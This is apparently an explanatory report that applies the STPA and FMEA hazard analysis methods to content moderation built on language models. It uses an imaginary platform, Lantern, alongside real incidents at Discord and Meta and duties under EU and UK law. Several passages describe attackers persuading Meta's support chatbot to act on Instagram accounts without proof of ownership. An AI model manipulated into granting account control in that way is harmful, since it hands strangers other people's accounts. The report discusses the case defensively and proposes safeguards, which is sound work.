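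The simulation measures how far the platform is from its targets for harmfulness, activity and engagement:

deviation score = Σ w × (s − r)²

Here s is the current level of one of these properties, r is its target and w is its weight. Tessa and colleagues call this score a "loss", but it's unrelated to a loss in STPA. They tested two strategies that use feedback. At each step, the "predictive" strategy estimates how each response would affect the platform over the next 50 steps. The "corrective" strategy reacts to the current gap from the targets, the accumulated gap and the latest change in the gap.

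Lower scores in this table are better. The "surge" is a temporary rise in harmful posts, such as might occur around an election.

| Strategy | Ordinary conditions | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.462 | 1.324 |
| Remove every post above a fixed level of harm | 0.645 | 1.263 |
| Match the penalty to the severity of each post | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Predictive | 0.080 | 0.908 |
| Corrective | 0.061 | 0.649 |

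The third strategy is the most relevant to Lantern. During the surge, more posts were severe enough for a ban, so the strategy banned many more people, and activity on the platform mostly did not recover. Each penalty was proportionate under the rule, but the combined effect was severe. R2 could therefore help even if the model labels every post correctly, because it makes a person consider the total number of bans.

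The ranking depends on the weights. In ordinary conditions, removing every post above a fixed level scored worse than doing nothing because it reduced activity and engagement, each of which counted as much as harmfulness. If harmfulness had been given at least 1.4 times the weight of either, fixed removal would have scored better than doing nothing.

The comparison also favours the two feedback strategies because they choose responses to reduce nearly the same score the researchers used to judge them. They are also given the average effect of each response, which a real platform would have to estimate. The simulated strategies use each post's actual level of harm, so they never misclassify a post. Tessa and colleagues describe how to add delays and limited budgets but haven't tested either. Lantern's team would have to add delays and labelling errors before using the simulation to study its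 own two scenarios.

### Two rows of an FMEA

For an FMEA of Lantern, the team first needs scoring scales. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) bases the scores on frequencies. Occurrence ranges from "unlikely", for failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases, to "inevitable", for those in more than 5%. The detection score is highest when a failure has more than a 20% chance of going unnoticed.

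That detection scale doesn't suit Lantern. In the two scenarios, 40% of wrongly banned users don't appeal and 90% of missed threats produce no report, so both failures would get the maximum score. The team uses the medical scale for occurrence and makes its own for detection.

| Failure | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model labels a permitted family photograph "severe" | The owner loses the account | The prompt describes the category too broadly | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
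| The model passes an indirect threat | The target gets no protection | The model takes the threat for a joke | 10 | 10 | 9 | 900 |

These scores describe the system before the bad prompt and the supplier's update. Missed threats get a 10 for occurrence because the model misses 20% of them. If the team divided the 80 daily misses by all 2 million posts, the rate would be 0.004%. The occurrence score would fall to 1 and the risk priority number to 90, the same as for the photographs. The team should therefore measure misses as a share of violating posts and false alarms as a share of permitted ones. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* also recommends that people from several professions set the scores together.

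The STPA's second loss scenario began with the supplier's update and treated the 80 threats a day missed before it as normal. The FMEA puts those missed threats at the top of the list, so Lantern should try to improve the model's recall even if the supplier never changes anything.

But the row about family photographs barely shows how one error could become 6,000 wrongful bans in a weekend. The STPA revealed the archive scan, the incomplete rollback and the early deletion of data because it covered how the parts of the system interact.

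## Would the analysis have caught real failures, and where does it fall short?

Lantern is imaginary, and it is easy to invent accidents that a method can catch, so real incidents are a harder test. The three in this table date from 2025 and 2026, and only Discord has published enough detail to show how its fault worked.

| Incident | What failed | Was a language model involved? | Time to detection | Type of unsafe control action |
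|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans at Discord, 2026 | Software banned accounts when it should have paused uploads, and the bans stayed in place | Apparently not | Five to ten weeks before the company explained it publicly | Wrongly given, then kept too long |
| Surge in false alarms at Meta, late 2025 | An unexplained bug | Unknown | Unknown | Wrongly given |
| Misuse of Meta's support chatbot, 2026 | Hackers used the chatbot against Instagram accounts | Presumably | Unknown | Probably wrongly given |

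### What went wrong at Discord and Meta

Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, uses software to compare uploaded images with known harmful material. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that the software wrongly matched pictures of chessboards and Minecraft inventories. One user said Discord had permanently suspended them for child sexual abuse material because of a Minecraft screenshot.

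Discord had planned for false alarms from such matching. The software was supposed to pause a user's uploads until a staff member had looked at the image. According to the company's statement in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, a bug banned the account instead. GMX reports that the bug also kept the ban in place after staff had cleared the account.

The reviewers made the right decision, but it had no effect. STPA covers this case directly, because its last step includes correct actions that aren't carried out. An accuracy test of the matching software would have counted the false matches but not the bans, and a test of the reviewers would have counted their decision as correct. Other methods could also find such a fault. An FMEA team could have asked how the step "pause uploads" might go wrong, or an engineer could have cleared a test account and tried to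 log in.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates the start of the problem to May and Discord's acknowledgement to 7 July. The bug banned about 8,200 accounts before the final weekend, an average of at least 120 a day, and 200 more during it, or about 100 a day. Since the final weekend was no worse than usual, the company seems to have reacted to public complaints rather than to a change in its own figures.

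Lantern's limit of 20 automatic bans an hour would probably have missed this fault, since Discord averaged only about five to ten. A daily search for accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned would have found it almost immediately. An STPA team would have needed to consider what happens after a reviewer's decision as well as the number of bans.

Discord says it has reversed all the bans, although a note from other users on its post disputes that. Discord's explanation does not involve a language model, and Dellinger writes that the company seemed to avoid calling the system AI. The incident is therefore evidence about the system around a model rather than a model's judgement.

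Meta has revealed much less about its fault. In its report on late 2025, Meta wrote that false positives rose by over 100% for "a very brief period" because of a bug, but it gave no dates and didn't explain the bug. It published the report in March 2026, when it was only beginning to deploy its more advanced AI systems, though it had been testing them since the previous autumn. Outsiders can't tell which system was at fault, though an older one may be more likely.

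Even a brief fault can affect many people at this scale. Meta's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 come to about 570,000 wrongful removals a day across Facebook and Instagram. If the usual rate was similar in the fourth quarter, each day at double that rate would have added another 570,000. One such day would raise the quarter's total by only about 1%, which would be hard to notice in a quarterly figure.

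Meta says it counts false positives partly to identify system changes that cause more mistakes. The count relies on samples labeled by people. When a category has too few samples, Meta applies the precision of a broader group, which could hide a fault confined to that category. An STPA team would probably have asked how soon this feedback reaches the engineers who can stop a faulty release. Without knowing what caused the bug, we can't say whether the team would also have found it.

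Constantin reports that in the third incident, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. This suggests that the chatbot could act on an account without reliable proof of who was asking.

### Hindsight makes any method look good

All three incidents fit STPA's types of unsafe control action, but this is very weak evidence that the analysis would have caught them. Nearly every accident involves an action that was missing, wrong, badly timed or wrongly prolonged, and anyone who already knows about Discord's bug can write the row that "predicts" it.

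A long list of hazards has the same advantage, because it will probably contain something close to the next failure. Hong and colleagues' analysis of a hiking app, for example, produced 1,159 hazards before they merged them. But the list doesn't help unless the team picks out the relevant hazard and builds a safeguard in time.

A fairer test would give several teams a description of a platform as it was before an incident they hadn't heard of. Some teams would use STPA, some would use FMEA, and others would rely on experience alone. Each team would name the ten safeguards it considered most urgent, and the researchers would check whether those safeguards would have prevented the incident. The test should include platforms that had no serious incident, to show how much effort teams using each method put into problems that never arise.

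A platform could also run this test on itself by recording its predictions now and checking them after a year. New failures to check them against might come soon. In addition to the No Kings and Lula cases, Wallace reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on a Florida Senate candidate in autumn 2026.

### Does STPA find hazards that other methods overlook?

The strongest claims for STPA come from its developers. In their *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas write that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more. The additional causes often involved software, or situations in which no part had failed. In some comparisons, the analysts didn't know that the design had already had an accident, and only STPA found its cause.

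Those blind comparisons are better evidence than a retelling of the Discord case, because the analysts did not know the outcomes in advance. But the summary was written by people with a stake in the method, and success on engineering systems may not carry over to a social platform.

A more independent comparison found a smaller difference. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid collisions. The two methods found almost all the same types of hazard. FMEA found more component failures, STPA found more software errors, and both found about equally many faulty interactions between parts. The two methods complemented each other in a similar way for Lantern.

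STPA can also overlook whatever its diagram leaves out. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* reviewed 31 papers that applied the method to systems with machine learning, many of them vehicles, ships or robots. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Leaving out development would be a serious omission in moderation, where skewed training labels can teach a model to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate.

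The review proposes an extension called DeepSTPA, which adds data preparation, training and the model's inner layers to the diagram. It compares DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA of an automatic braking system, mainly on how much more of the system it covers. More control actions give analysts more places to look for hazards, but a longer list isn't necessarily more useful. A platform that rents its model would also struggle to add these parts to its diagram, because it can't see how the supplier trained the model.

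These comparisons cover the hazards that analysts found. They don't measure whether products became safer afterwards, which a platform would most want to know when deciding whether to pay for an analysis.

### The labour, and the dependence on who does it

Hazard analysis takes skilled people away from other work. Rismani and colleagues did six analyses of an image generator, which took the lead researcher roughly 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting workshops, interviews and colleagues' feedback. These were only illustrations, so a full analysis of a large platform would take far longer.

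If each of Discord's 8,400 wrongful bans took ten minutes of staff time to sort out, the total would be 1,400 hours. A 70-hour analysis with a one-in-twenty chance of preventing the fault would save, on average, as much time as it took, not counting the work of building the safeguards. A small forum with volunteer moderators could reasonably limit its analysis to one question, such as how a member might lose an account by mistake.

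It is harder to answer the objection that two teams would produce two different analyses. Comparing lists that several people made separately helps, and the overlap also gives a rough idea of how much they have all missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations:

estimated total = (hazards A found × hazards B found) / hazards both found

Suppose one analyst finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. Together they have found 42, which leaves about 18 undiscovered. The formula assumes that the analysts work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both will tend to notice the obvious ones, so the number of undiscovered hazards is probably higher than 18. The estimate also excludes hazards outside the scope they share.

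### No probabilities, and no agreement on what counts as a loss

STPA doesn't show which scenarios are likely. The review of 31 papers lists attempts to fill this gap by combining STPA with methods that estimate reliability.

A platform can measure many of its error rates, but multiplying them can understate the risk when errors share a cause. Suppose Discord's engineers had estimated a 1% chance that the software would issue bans instead of pauses, and a 1% chance that it would fail to lift bans after review. If the two faults were independent, the chance of both would be one in 10,000. But one bug caused both, so the true chance would have been closer to one in 100. STPA is useful before anyone multiplies the rates, because a diagram can show that two safeguards depend on the same software.

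A deeper difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as a loss in content moderation, whereas passengers and airlines agree that a plane crash is one. Some users of a social platform think removing a cruel joke prevents a harm, and others think it causes one. An STPA team can list both harms, as Lantern's did, but the method can't determine how many wrongful removals are worth accepting to prevent one missed threat. Hu's formula represents this judgement as λ, and people with different politics will make it differently.

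Many requirements don't depend on settling this dispute. Hardly anyone wants a ban to continue after staff have lifted it, or an account's data to disappear before an appeal. But the threshold for removing a post does depend on it, so a team that presents its preferred threshold as a safety requirement makes a political choice look like a technical one. The team should state whose losses it gave priority and let the people who bear the other losses object.

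### Attackers and unpredictable models

Unlike worn mechanical parts, people who spread abuse change their behaviour to avoid detection, so a list of their coded terms will soon be out of date. Researchers have developed variants of STPA for this problem. With one variant, STPA-sec, analysts look for ways outsiders could exploit the system. Five of the 31 papers in the review consider security as well as safety.

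The analysis stays useful for longer if it describes the dangerous state rather than the trick that led to it. "A stranger controls someone's account" is a hazard whatever words persuaded a chatbot to allow it. The safeguard is to require proof of ownership through a channel the chatbot can't override. Attackers may then target that channel, so the team still has to repeat the analysis, and have people attack the new safeguard before anyone relies on it.

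A related objection is that nobody can list a language model's response to every possible post, whereas engineers can specify what a valve should do at each pressure. In Hu's test, even swapping the answer letters reversed some models' errors. DeepSTPA attempts to examine the model's internals, which may work for a small vision network whose layers have fairly clear functions. The same approach would probably not explain why a large language model misread a joke.

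A platform can often do without such an explanation. The team can assume that the model might give any verdict on any post, and then limit the consequences, as Lantern's cap on automatic bans does. This works much better for false alarms than for misses, because a platform can reverse a suspension, but a missed threat stays up until someone else finds it.

### Paperwork without change

A platform could complete every table and change nothing. I think this is the most serious practical objection, because the method produces requirements but gives no one the power to enforce them. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta employees say some moderation teams have shrunk or disappeared. A requirement that such a team investigate every alarm would have no effect.

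The best protection is to make failures visible. If each requirement has a test, as Lantern's do, an outsider can ask whether a failed test has ever delayed a launch. If a platform has released hundreds of prompts without one such delay, either its engineers are exceptionally careful or the tests don't matter. Rerunning a few of the tests without warning the staff involved would help show which is true.

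### Who could require a hazard analysis?

Several bodies can require platforms to assess risk. The table covers the main duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. Neither law prescribes STPA, FMEA or any other hazard analysis method.

| Duty | Who has to act | What they have to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Identify and assess systemic risks from their services | Every year, and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
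| Article 35 | The same companies | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks | As the assessment requires |
| Article 37 | The same companies | Pay independent auditors to check compliance | At least once a year |
| Online Safety Act | Services within its scope that carry users' content, including small ones | Assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, of harm to children | Before significant changes to design or operation, with regular updates |

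Article 34 requires platforms to consider how their moderation systems and their enforcement of their own terms influence risks, which comes close to the subject of a hazard analysis. These risks include damage to fundamental rights such as free expression, so false alarms count as well as misses. Platforms must also consider how severe and probable the risks are. An STPA could explain much of what causes the risks, but it would not satisfy this requirement by itself because it gives no probabilities.

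The measures suggested in Article 35 include changing moderation processes, testing algorithms and strengthening internal supervision. Lantern's requirements would fit easily into these categories. The Commission can issue guidelines on such measures, so it could recommend hazard analysis without a new law.

Auditors under Article 37 check whether a company has met its duties, including those in Articles 34 and 35. If their opinion isn't fully positive, they must recommend improvements, and the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out or why it won't. Auditors usually arrive after the platform has made its design choices, so an audit doesn't replace a hazard analysis. But auditors could test whether the documented safeguards work in the live system.

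The Online Safety Act requires a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends four steps: understand the harms, assess the risks, decide on measures and put them in place, then report and review. It also asks services to consider both the likelihood and the impact of harm. The illegal content assessment mainly covers what users might encounter, so it is better suited to identifying the risk of missed illegal content than the risk of wrongful bans. The Act separately requires its largest category of services to assess how their safety measures affect free expression and privacy.

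Both laws require some assessments before a major change, and platforms need to know whether a new prompt or model version counts as one. Lantern's staff changed one definition on a Friday evening and wrongly banned 6,000 people. A regulator could clarify the duty by stating that any change to the rules for automatic bans needs an assessment, even if it alters only a few words.

Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the Digital Services Act, and up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, under the Online Safety Act.

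The Oversight Board has no such power over the industry, but the inquiry it opened on 1 October 2026 will lead to guidance for all companies that moderate with language models. The Board says these companies must address risks to human rights "including at the design stage", which is when a hazard analysis is most useful. In its call for comments, the Board asks for ways to test and audit these systems but names no method, so safety engineers could still propose one.

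The Board has also called for independent oversight while Meta moves to the new systems, and for enough data to judge how well they perform. Its general recommendations aren't binding, even on Meta. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of them and had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80%. That figure combines changes Meta has promised to make with changes it has only agreed to consider.
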